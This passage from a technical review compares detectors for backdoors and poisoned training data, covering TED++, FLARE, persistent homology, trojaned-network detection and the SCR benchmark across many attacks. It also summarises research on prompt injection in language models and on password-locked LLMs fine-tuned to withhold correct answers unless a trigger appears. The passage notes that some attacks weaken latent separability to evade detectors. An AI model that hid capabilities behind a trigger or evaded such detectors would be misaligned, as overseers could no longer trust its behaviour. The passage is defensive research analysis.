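A defender cannot observe the surface directly, so TED++ estimates the tube's width from the reference images. It finds the reference image of the predicted class that is nearest to the input, then measures how far that image is from its own nearest neighbours, usually half of the class. The input is outside the tube if it is farther from that image than all of these neighbours are. For example, the nearest reference bird might be 6 units from the input but at most 4 units from its neighbours. With 50 reference images, TED would rank the input 1 if no other image were nearer, but TED++ would rank it 50 because it is outside the tube.

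(The paper's formula for the tube's width differs from this description, but with only two reference images per class the formula would give a width of zero.)

The table shows the average AUC over nine attacks.

| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | GTSRB, TED | GTSRB, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
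| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

In Le and colleagues' results, TED's average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.83 with 50 clean images and fell just below 0.7 only with 20. These averages do not support their statement that the AUC falls below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images. Some attacks were harder to detect than average, and against one of them the AUC was already 0.64 with 100 images.

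TED++ did worse than TED against some attacks. With five CIFAR-10 images per class, TED had an AUC of 0.992 against a blended trigger, compared with 0.921 for TED++. Against slight warping, the AUCs were 0.965 for TED and 0.917 for TED++. If the order of neighbours already exposes a trigger, TED++'s distance check may mainly add false alarms.

Both methods still need clean images from the right classes. When 40% of the classes had no reference images, TED++ compared inputs from those classes with reference images from the most likely class that had them. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

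TED++ did well against the two attacks that weaken latent separability, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.931 on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues conclude that triggered and clean images remain separable in most layers, even if they mix in the layer that defenders usually examine. This is good evidence for examining several layers. However, the designers of those attacks did not try to evade TED++, so we can learn little from this result about how it would do against an attacker who does.

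### From inputs to training samples

To search a training set with TED, a defender would train a model on the suspect data and then compute a trajectory for every training sample. The reference images would have to come from a trusted source. If the defender took them from the suspect data, some of the reference "birds" might be triggered aeroplanes. The other triggered aeroplanes would lie close to these from the first layer onwards and so get good ranks.

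The threshold would also need to be chosen carefully, because a network may fit its training images more closely than the new images in the reference set. Even if the usual threshold still applied, it would flag about 2,500 clean images in CIFAR-10, compared with only 500 poisoned images in total at a poisoning rate of 1%.

TED would probably also miss many clean-label attacks in training data, because a poisoned cat labelled "cat" may have other cats around it at every layer. The odd trajectory appears only after training, when the attacker puts the trigger on a different kind of image.

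*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) searches training data across layers without a clean reference set. For each training image, it collects the most unusual activation from every feature map (the output of one of the network's image filters) and joins these values into one list, rather than ranking neighbours. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters and flags the one that stays together over a wider range of densities, because images with the same trigger should form a compact group. FLARE leaves out some of the last layers if clean images there split into tight clusters by class.

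Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. It caught at least 95% of the poison in 21 of them and 80.5% in the other, and never flagged more than 0.3% of clean images. In seven of the attacks, the attacker relabelled triggered images from each class as the next class. Activation clustering caught almost none of this poison, while FLARE caught at least 95%.

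The high poisoning rate helps a method that looks for clusters. FLARE also depends on a threshold that determines which layers it leaves out. Raising this threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false positive rate under a clean-label attack from 0% to 33.9%, and a defender could not measure this error.

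## Persistent homology of corrupted data and poisoned models

Clustering methods such as FLARE can find poisoned samples only if they form a separate group. Persistent homology detects loops as well as clusters, so it might reveal a change in the shape of the data even when the poisoned samples are mixed in with the clean ones. Researchers have applied it to mislabelled images, language models under attack and collections of backdoored networks. Most of these experiments compare sets of points that the researchers had already sorted into clean and corrupted, so they look for a signature of the group as a whole.

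### How the method records clusters and loops

In a set of separate points, each point is its own cluster when the distance threshold is zero. As the threshold gradually rises, a link joins any two points that are no farther apart than the threshold, and a filled triangle covers the area between any three points that are all linked to each other. Clusters merge as links appear, and sometimes a chain of links closes around an empty space and forms a loop. The loop disappears when filled triangles cover the space.

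The method records the distance at which each cluster merges into another and the distances at which each loop opens and closes. A loop's lifetime is the difference between its two distances. A barcode is the full list of these intervals.

Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate clusters below a distance threshold of 1. At 1, all four sides appear. Three mergers reduce the four clusters to one, and the sides form a loop. At about 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill in the loop, so its lifetime is about 0.41.

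| Points | Merging distances | Loop opens | Loop closes | Lifetime | Lifetime divided by sum of merging distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Square with sides of 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Rectangle, 1 by 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Unit square with a fifth point at its centre | 0.71 four times | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The larger square has the same shape as the unit square, but its loop lasts twice as long. A network that doubled all its activations would also double every lifetime. To separate shape from scale, researchers use ratios such as the one in the last column, which changes for the rectangle but not for the larger square. The number of loops also stays the same when the whole cloud is scaled up.

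A loop is a property of the whole set of points. Removing any one corner of the square destroys the loop, so no corner is more responsible for it than the others. Adding a point in the middle also destroys it, even though the corners have not moved. A defender therefore cannot tell from a long-lived loop in a dataset which samples to delete.

Clusters are easier to trace back to their members. Suppose 50 poisoned images lie in a tight cluster far from the 5,000 clean images in their class. The two groups merge only at a large distance, so cutting that last link gives a list of 50 suspect images. This is an old form of clustering, and it fails if a few stray images bridge the gap. The separate cluster is also easy to miss in summary statistics. If most merging distances are about 1 and the gap is 10, that one link raises the average by less than 0.002.

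### Mislabelled images

In their CIFAR-10 experiment with random label errors, Sun and colleagues gave 25% or 50% of the training images a label drawn at random from all ten classes, so about a tenth of those images kept their correct label. At several stages of training, they compared the loops among mislabelled images with those among correctly labelled images, always drawing from the same 4,000 images.

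After 10 epochs, they detected no difference between the mislabelled and correctly labelled images. After 25, only the number of loops differed, and only at the lower noise setting. After 50, the mislabelled images had higher values on all four statistics below. The table gives the ratio of the mislabelled group's value to the correctly labelled group's.

| Statistic after 50 epochs | 25% selected | 50% selected |
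|---|---|---|
| Total lifetime of loops | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Total lifetime divided by sum of merging distances | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Total lifetime divided by largest distance between two points | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

Enlarging the whole cloud would not change the last three statistics, so the groups differ in more than scale. But the difference may be describable without loops. For each group, Sun and colleagues generated artificial points from bell-shaped distributions with the same mean and covariance as the real images of each class. They then calculated how much the loop lifetime of the real images exceeded that of the artificial points, and found no detectable difference between the groups. The extra loops among mislabelled images may therefore come from how each class spreads out in different directions, which a covariance matrix already records. Eight training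 runs per setting may be too few to detect a small remaining difference.

The difference appeared before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. After 50 epochs, the network still predicted the original label for 71% to 79% of the mislabelled images and the assigned wrong label for only 7% to 11%. Persistent homology can therefore detect an effect of the bad labels before it is visible in most of the network's predictions.

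Sun and colleagues also tested whether persistent homology can estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. They trained networks at known noise levels in five settings and used linear regression to predict the noise level from measurements taken after 10 epochs. The total lifetime of loops predicted the noise level with an average R² of 0.908. The average length of the activation vectors, which is much simpler to compute, reached 0.936. Without the runs in which every label was random, R² fell to 0.729 for loops and 0.892 for vector length.

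A defender could not use one cutoff for every model, because label noise raises the total loop lifetime in some models and lowers it in others. In the image experiments, noisier labels went with shorter total lifetimes after 10 epochs. In a language model trained to classify news articles, selecting half the labels for random relabelling raised the total from 18.1 to 53.1. Longer training does not make the direction consistent. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the total for noisy training eventually overtook the total for clean training, but in the deeper ResNet-34 it stayed lower at every stage measured.

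The size of the effect also depends on which labels are exchanged. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues compared label errors between similar classes with errors between dissimilar ones. After 50 epochs, the total loop lifetime was about 45% higher for the dissimilar classes. If the same is true of deliberate attacks, an attacker could leave a smaller trace by relabelling images as a similar class.

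In Sun and colleagues' artificial task, the longest-lived loops did not point to the samples with flipped labels. But the total loop lifetime rose from 8.4 to 11.1 in one run when the researchers flipped half of the labels near the boundary. They warn that filtering data by persistence alone could remove valid examples, including those from under-represented groups.

None of these experiments involved an attack. The network has to memorise random label errors one by one because they have nothing in common that it could use as a shortcut. Images that share a trigger may form a compact group, so the loops that appear late in training on random errors are weak evidence about what a backdoor would do.

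*A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses connectivity to select individual samples. The method links each sample to its nearest neighbours in representation space and keeps the largest connected group in each class. It then removes samples from the edge of that group, where links are less reliable, judging each by its neighbours. The method decides whether to keep each sample, but it doesn't use loops and again addresses label errors. A backdoor would probably be harder to remove this way if the network had already moved the triggered images into the main group of their target class.

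### Prompt injection and password-locked language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2026) applies persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of its experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. The paper calls these inputs "poisoned", but the attacker targets the model while it is in use and does not tamper with its training data.

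They used more than 62,000 inputs, some clean and some containing an injected instruction. For each input, they took the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word), because a language model has processed the whole text by then. At each of five layers, they drew 64 random sets of 4,096 activations from clean inputs and 64 sets of the same size from injected inputs. Each set forms a cloud of points with its own barcode.

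They reduced each barcode to 41 numbers. Thirty-five of these are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each of five quantities: the distance at which clusters merge, and the opening distance, closing distance, lifetime and ratio of opening to closing distance of the loops. The other six are the count, total length and entropy of the intervals, calculated separately for clusters and loops.

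Entropy measures how evenly the total length is shared out. If *pᵢ* is the share that belongs to interval *i*, the entropy is

*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Two loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of 0.69. If one lasts nine times as long as the other, the entropy is 0.33.

Many of the 41 numbers were strongly correlated with others, so Fay and colleagues dropped those. They trained a simple classifier on 70% of the clouds and tested it on the rest. It identified every test cloud correctly, at every layer they examined and in all six models.

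Point clouds from injected inputs usually had fewer loops than those from clean inputs. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, for example, they had about 155 fewer on average. Their loops also opened at larger distances and lasted longer, and their clusters merged at larger distances. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the points themselves are more spread out. But at the last layer of the smallest model, the injected clouds had more loops than the clean ones, and in the largest model, which had more loops varied by layer.

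### What perfect classification of clouds shows

Each cloud in this test is wholly clean or wholly injected, so classifying clouds is much easier than detecting single injected inputs. If a score were on average 0.1 standard deviations higher for injected inputs than for clean ones, its AUC on single inputs would be about 0.53, barely better than chance. But the score's average over 4,096 independent inputs would have a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a cutoff halfway between the clean and injected averages would classify about 99.9% of clouds correctly.

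This advantage disappears if the cloud mixes clean and injected inputs, as a poisoned training set would. If 1% of the inputs in a clean cloud were replaced with injected ones, its average would move by 0.001 standard deviations, about a sixteenth of the ordinary variation between clean clouds. The perfect result therefore does not mean that the method could detect a small share of poisoned samples in a dataset, let alone identify them.

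The clouds also overlap. Together, the 128 clouds for a layer contain about 524,000 activations drawn from about 62,000 inputs, so each input appears about eight times on average. Fay and colleagues split the clouds, not the inputs, into training and test sets, so a test cloud may share many activations with the training clouds. This probably does not explain the result in the later layers, where they also classified clouds perfectly using only 30 clouds of each type with 100 activations in each. Those smaller clouds would overlap much less.

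For comparison, they trained linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected activations. The classifiers labeled each activation separately. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis, single activations | Logistic regression, single activations | Persistent homology, clouds of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
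| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The columns measure different tasks, so persistent homology's better result at layer 1 does not show that it is the better method. Linear discriminant analysis classified single inputs almost as accurately as persistent homology classified clouds of thousands. Anyone with labelled examples of an attack would do better with the linear classifier. Fay and colleagues present persistent homology as a way to understand how the activations differ, and as a complement to linear methods.

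The most informative statistic was the mean merging distance of clusters, which ranked first at every layer of Mistral 7B. The merging distances are the lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects all the points, so their mean largely measures how closely the points are spaced and has little to do with loops. It is closely related to the distance to the nearest neighbour. The result therefore resembles the finding by Huang and colleagues that poisoned images in CLIP have sparse neighbourhoods, but the statistic here is an average over a whole cloud of points.

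The number of loops, which does not depend on scale, also helped the classifier, so the difference is not only in spacing. However, the injected inputs contained an additional request, often a harmful one from a collection of safety tests. Some of the difference in shape may therefore come from the subject matter of these requests rather than from an attacker having inserted them.

### The backdoor experiment

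Fay and colleagues also planted a backdoor in two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the models on 3,347 questions related to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared once with a password and the correct answer, and once without the password and with a wrong answer. The models then withheld correct answers unless the prompt contained the password.

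The researchers compared activations on prompts with the password (the unlocked state) and without it (the locked state). The classifier again identified every cloud correctly. But both kinds of cloud came from the same backdoored model, so the result does not show that the classifier can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, or identify which fine-tuning examples planted the backdoor. Adding a password to a prompt might change the activations even in a model without a backdoor. Running the same prompts through the original models would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

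The direction of the difference was less consistent than for prompt injection. The table shows the average opening distance of loops in the unlocked state minus the average in the locked state.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +0.67 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +14.65 |

In Llama, loops opened at larger distances in the locked state at every layer. In Mistral, this held only for the first two layers in the table, and by the last layer the difference was large and in the opposite direction. A defender who had learned the pattern from one model or layer could misread it in another.

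A further test used prompt injections from a public competition, including some that contestants had designed to evade a detector based on activations. Fay and colleagues found 12 loops in the clean cloud and 4 in the attack cloud. But the clean cloud had 64 points and the attack cloud 50, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. The difference in size is probably too small to explain a drop from 12 to 4, but counts this low from a single pair of clouds are weak evidence. The two sets may also differ in style, because a language model wrote the clean examples and contestants wrote the attacks. The mean merging distance was lower for the attacks, at 51.7 compared with 55.4, although the median was higher.

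### Scores for single inputs

Two of Fay and colleagues' other measurements do give each input its own value. For one of them, they took an input's 30 nearest neighbours, found the direction in which these varied most, and divided the variance in all other directions by the variance in that one. A low ratio means the neighbours lie roughly along a line. They calculated it for the change in the model's activations rather than the activations themselves.

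In the early layers, clean inputs had higher average ratios than injected ones. In the middle layers, injections that the model followed or ignored had higher average ratios than clean inputs, while injections that it refused usually had low ratios. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because this gave the largest difference between clean and injected inputs, so the difference may be smaller on new data. They report averages for each group, so the results do not show how many individual inputs the ratio could identify.

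The other measurement treats each of the model's neurons as a point on a plane, with its activations at one layer and the next as the two coordinates. Mistral 7B has 4,096 such neurons per layer, so each input produces 4,096 points and one barcode. Loops form when some neurons change their activations much more than others between the two layers.

Fay and colleagues computed these barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected inputs. In Mistral, the total loop lifetime was longer for clean inputs in the early layers and for injected inputs in the later layers. In the smallest model, it was longer for clean inputs throughout. The difference in Mistral disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how particular neurons change from layer to layer. This approach could in principle score training samples one by one, but the evidence again consists of averages and comes from prompt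 injection.

### Detecting backdoored models from their neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, had already used neurons as points, but their aim was to decide whether a whole model contains a backdoor. They run a set of images through the network and calculate the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers. The distance between two neurons is 1 minus their correlation, so neurons with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.1 apart even if they are not directly connected. Persistent homology then produces one barcode for the whole network.

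They trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on MNIST. In the backdoored networks, the clusters merged at smaller distances on average, meaning the neurons were more strongly correlated. The longest-lived loop also lasted longer. This loop often contained a link between a neuron near the input and one near the output in backdoored networks, but hardly ever did in clean networks.

Zheng and colleagues interpret these links as shortcuts. A small trigger is a simple local pattern that neurons near the input can recognise. If the trigger determines the final answer, neurons near the output must respond whenever those early neurons do, so the two groups' activations become correlated. There is less reason to expect a shortcut when the network can recognise the trigger only in its later layers.

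This comparison used the poisoned training data, including images with the trigger, but a defender who downloads a finished model usually has only a few clean images. For this situation, Zheng and colleagues made many copies of each clean image, changing one pixel or small patch at a time. These copies produced similar differences between clean and backdoored networks. Zheng and colleagues also proved that the estimated barcode approaches the true one as the number of inputs grows, and that the number of inputs needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The theorem bounds the error in estimating a barcode, but does not imply that a backdoor must change the barcode.

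The detector is a small neural network that classifies a model as clean or backdoored using 12 topological statistics computed from it. It is trained on other models labelled as clean or backdoored. The table compares it with a classifier that uses the correlations directly and with three earlier detectors. The AUCs are for telling backdoored models from clean ones, rather than poisoned samples from clean ones.

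| Models tested | Correlations without topology | Best of three earlier detectors | Topological detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Competition data, ResNet | – | 0.62 | 0.87 |
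| Competition data, DenseNet | – | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Topology clearly helped in the first four tests, where the researchers poisoned 20% of the data and used the same trigger shape throughout. In the clean-label test, the correlations alone were enough. The results were weaker on models from a public competition, which had randomly shaped triggers and poisoning rates between 5% and 50%. On the competition's DenseNet models, the topological detector classified 62% correctly, and the best earlier detector 63%. This may be because a DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, so neurons in distant layers may be correlated even without a backdoor.

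This is direct evidence about poisoned models, unlike the experiments with label errors and prompt injection. But the detector must be trained on dozens of labelled models, which is practical for small image classifiers but very expensive for large language models. It also classifies whole models, so a developer who learns that a model has a backdoor would still need another method to find the poisoned samples in its training data.

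### Topological change in ordinary fine-tuning

A change in topology does not by itself mean that anyone has poisoned a model. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured the same 41 statistics while fine-tuning four language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used a standard set of conversations for making models more helpful and less harmful, with no attack. At each stage, they ran the same 750 prompts through the model and computed barcodes from its activations.

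The topology changed in all four models, mostly early in training. In one of the smaller models, the change peaked after about 20 of 300 steps. Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the stages for comparison. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, more of the change occurred in the first third of training with the original order than with the shuffled order.

The entropy of the merging distances fell in the three models that had not previously been trained to follow instructions and rose in the fourth, which had. A defender who took a simpler topology as a sign of an attack could therefore raise a false alarm over ordinary fine-tuning. The model's behaviour would not necessarily explain the change, because the three models where entropy fell refused about 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout.

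Malhotra and colleagues also checked whether simpler measurements could replace persistent homology. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points all showed the early change, but they soon returned to their usual levels while the loops kept changing. Persistent homology therefore captured something besides the cloud's position and size. Because the random samples overlapped and were not independent, the researchers averaged 64 of them into a single observation before comparing conditions.

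This experiment compares stages of a model's training, while Fay and colleagues compare different inputs to a trained model, so the results do not conflict. But to check a fine-tuning dataset this way, a developer would first need to know how much the topology changes when the same model trains on similar data from a trusted source. Even an unusually large change would not identify the samples that caused it.

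## Nine detectors compared on twelve backdoor attacks

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors that try to pick out individual poisoned images, using the same poisoned datasets for all of them. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for 30 settings in total. Eight of the detectors came from earlier work, and the ninth was their own, SCR.

### How SCR scores an image

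SCR subtracts from each image's representation *h* the closest blend of the 30 trusted images with the same label. If their representations are *c*₁ to *c*₃₀, the blend uses the weights that minimise

‖*h* − Σⱼ *wⱼcⱼ*‖², with every *wⱼ* ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *wⱼ* = 1.

This leaves the residual *r* = *h* − Σⱼ *wⱼcⱼ*. The image's score is the extent of its residual along *u*, the estimated shift that poisoned images in the class share:

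*s* = *r* · *u* / ‖*u*‖.

SCR filters only the classes its screening flags for an unusually strong shift, and it uses the trusted images to set the score cutoff.

In the invented example below, a class has two trusted images with representations at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 1) to every representation.

| Image | Position | Residual from best blend | Size of that residual | Score along the shift | Residual from nearest trusted image |
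|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Poisoned | (6, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−4, 1) |
| Poisoned | (9, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Clean, ordinary | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| Clean, unusual | (3, −2) | (0, −2) | 2 | −2 | (3, −2) |

Blending removes the ordinary variation along the horizontal axis, so all three poisoned images have the same residual. The unusual clean image has the largest residual, but that residual points in the opposite direction, and the image gets the lowest score.

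### Results in 30 settings

The table gives each detector's average true positive rate, then average false positive rate, in percent. The last column counts the settings in which the detector caught less than 80% of the poison, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure.

| Detector | Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Shared shift away from trusted images | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 0 |
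| CT | Images a model still fits despite random labels | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 7 |
| SPECTRE | High-variance directions after whitening | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | 11 |
| PSBD | Shifts in the model's predictions | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 12 |
| AGPD | Gradients of activations | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 12 |
| SCAn | Two identities within one class | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 13 |
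| SAM-Beatrix | Beatrix on a differently trained model | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 14 |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 16 |
| FLARE | Compact clusters across layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | 17 |

Every detector except SCR failed against at least one attack on each dataset, often missing all of the poison. Of these detectors, CT failed least often, but it caught none of the poison in six of its seven failures.

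FLARE did much worse in this comparison than in the tests by Hou and colleagues, perhaps because they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, while Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5%. When 1% were poisoned, FLARE caught only 7% of the images with a plain patch.

### Classes with more poison than clean images

SPECTRE had an advantage in this comparison because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. It still detected only about 66% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

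Much of this shortfall comes from how the experiments distribute the poison. The poisoning rate is a share of the whole dataset, but nearly all the attacks put all the poison under one label, and a CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images. A poisoning rate of 5% therefore adds 2,500 poisoned images to a class with about 500 clean ones. Picking 2,500 images from that class at random would catch about 83% of the poison. SPECTRE caught between 81.7% and 82.9% in the three attacks at that rate, slightly less than random selection would.

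On Tiny ImageNet, the patch attack put 1,000 poisoned images into a class with about 500 clean ones. SPECTRE flagged 508 poisoned images and about 490 clean ones, so it must have ranked nearly every clean image as more suspicious than about half of the poisoned ones. One would expect this from a method that treats the minority in a class as outliers. In the two CIFAR-100 attacks where poisoned images were clearly the minority, SPECTRE caught 85% and 100% of them.

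SCR avoids this problem because the trusted images determine what counts as normal, regardless of which group is larger. But a defender could easily notice, without either method, that one class had become six times as large as the others. These settings therefore exaggerate SCR's practical advantage over SPECTRE.

(One of SPECTRE's figures also looks like a misprint. Its false positive rate against a CIFAR-10 attack called COMBAT appears as 32.90%, but SPECTRE flags about as many images as the attacker poisoned, which implies 3.29%. Its average on CIFAR-10 would then be 0.6% instead of 3.1%.)

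### Where the false positives fall

SCR's low false positive rates are averages over the whole dataset, including classes it never filters. In the example Yang and colleagues illustrate, the screening selected only the attacked class for filtering. If this is typical, nearly all the false positives fall in the attacked class.

On CIFAR-10, the average rate of 2.0% amounts to about 960 clean images, or about a fifth of one class. On CIFAR-100, 0.43% is about 210 images, or more than 40% of a class, and the share of a class is similar on Tiny ImageNet. Against TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from one class, SCR flagged about 2,900 clean CIFAR-10 images, or more than half of the target class.

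Yang and colleagues compared retraining after deleting the images SCR flagged with retraining after deleting exactly the poisoned ones. Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.4 percentage points on every dataset, but accuracy on the target class was lower with SCR by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. SCR removed the backdoors, with average attack success rates below 1%. Deleting the same number of images from each class at random left average success rates of 94%, 67% and 60%.

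Against the plain patch on CIFAR-10, SCR caught 491 of 500 poisoned images and flagged about 505 clean ones, so its precision was 49%. Over the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, precision ranged from 22% to 88% and was generally higher when there were more poisoned images. This precision is high enough for removing a backdoor but too low for tracing who planted it.

### When latent separability fails

Yang and colleagues tested both the ordinary blended trigger and a variant, Adap-Blend, which is one of the attacks designed to weaken latent separability. The results for SCAn and Beatrix show how much difference the variant makes to detection.

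SCAn splits each representation into a part that identifies the class and a part that captures variation, such as pose or lighting, which it assumes all classes share. According to *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), SCAn treats a class as poisoned if two identities describe it much better than one. Beatrix uses Gram matrices, which record products of pairs of activations, so it can detect unusual combinations of activations even when their averages look normal.

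The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector caught.

| Dataset | SCAn, Blended | SCAn, Adap-Blend | Beatrix, Blended | Beatrix, Adap-Blend | SCR, Blended | SCR, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | Missed the class | 96.2% | 40.8% | 100% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | Missed the class | 76.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | Missed the class | 48.1% | 7.0% | 100% | 98.7% |

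SCAn flagged no clean images under the ordinary blended attack, but under Adap-Blend it failed to identify the poisoned class on any dataset. The same failure, counted as zero detection, lowered its averages elsewhere in the comparison. Whenever it identified the right class, it caught at least 90% of the poisoned images. Under Adap-Blend on Tiny ImageNet, Beatrix flagged 7.0% of the poisoned images and 5.3% of the clean ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

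SCR's success suggests that Adap-Blend hides the trigger's shift within the ordinary variation of the class but doesn't remove it. The same effect can be seen more directly with BAAT, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images overlapped with clean ones in a two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 representations. The two groups were much easier to tell apart once SCR had subtracted the blends. How well a detector can separate poison therefore depends partly on what it has already accounted for. These attacks predate SCR, though, and their designers did not try to evade it.

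Separation also depends on how the defender trains the network. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well after small changes. This raised the average true positive rate on CIFAR-100 from 37% to 69%, but reduced the share of blended images caught on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 73%.

Detection may also depend on the stage of training. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *CSC* that poisoned samples form isolated clusters early in training, so a detector that examines only the finished model could miss them. Gao and colleagues, however, tracked each sample's loss, which measures how badly the model fits it, and found that poisoned and clean samples differ more once training has nearly converged. Their detector, Telltale, converts each sample's later losses into frequencies and looks for clusters. Using only the later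 losses raised its true positive rate for a patch from 90% to almost 100% and cut its false positive rate from 2.1% to 0.2%.

### Individual oddness and a shared shift

Yang and colleagues replaced the parts of SCR one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table again gives average true and false positive rates in percent.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
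| Full method | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| Subtract the average of all trusted images | 90.5 / 0.6 | 77.5 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 0.0 |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1 / 0.4 | 88.4 / 0.0 | 65.6 / 0.0 |
| Subtract only the nearest | 18.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Score by the size of the residual | 70.2 / 0.7 | 16.0 / 0.0 | 25.5 / 0.0 |
| Filter every class | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |

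The invented example shows why subtracting only the nearest trusted image works badly. The residuals then contain ordinary differences between two images, such as a change of pose, which can be much larger than the trigger's shift. These differences also vary in direction, which makes the shift harder to estimate. Averaging five neighbours cancels some of them.

The altered version flagged no poisoned images and almost no clean ones on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, probably because the poisoned classes never passed the screening. The ablation also measures differences from a few trusted images, not the spacing among the suspect images. The zeros therefore do not show that nearest neighbours contain no information about poison. None of the nine detectors scores images by k-distance or LID, so the comparison gives little evidence of how those scores would have performed.

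Scoring by the size of the residual gives an image a high score if it differs from trusted images in any way, whether because it contains a trigger or because it shows a cat in a costume. Scoring along the shared shift ignores differences in other directions, so a small displacement can count as evidence because hundreds of other images have it too. The comparison isn't quite even, since the size-based version also flagged fewer clean images and would have caught more poison with a looser cutoff. But the gap on CIFAR-100 is still large, with the size-based version catching 16% of the poison and the shared-shift version almost 100%.

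The last row shows a drawback of looking for a shared shift. SCR estimates a direction in every class, including clean ones, where the best-fitting direction reflects only chance patterns. The images used to estimate that direction then score higher along it than the trusted images do. Without screening, SCR flagged about half or more of all clean images. Its sample-level scores are therefore useful only after a group-level signature has identified the class to filter.

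Measuring a shared shift also requires enough poisoned images. In all 30 settings, poison made up at least 9% of the target class, even when it was only 0.1% of the dataset. In the CLIP experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, k-distance detected poisoned images even though each was usually the only one in its batch. Looking for individually unusual images may therefore work better when poison is rare and isolated, while looking for a shared shift may work better when it is concentrated in one class. Nobody has yet compared SCR and k-distance on the same data.

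### How far these scores transfer

SCR assumes the attacker targets a single class. Its screening compares each class with the others, so an attacker who targeted many classes could make a strong shift look typical. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

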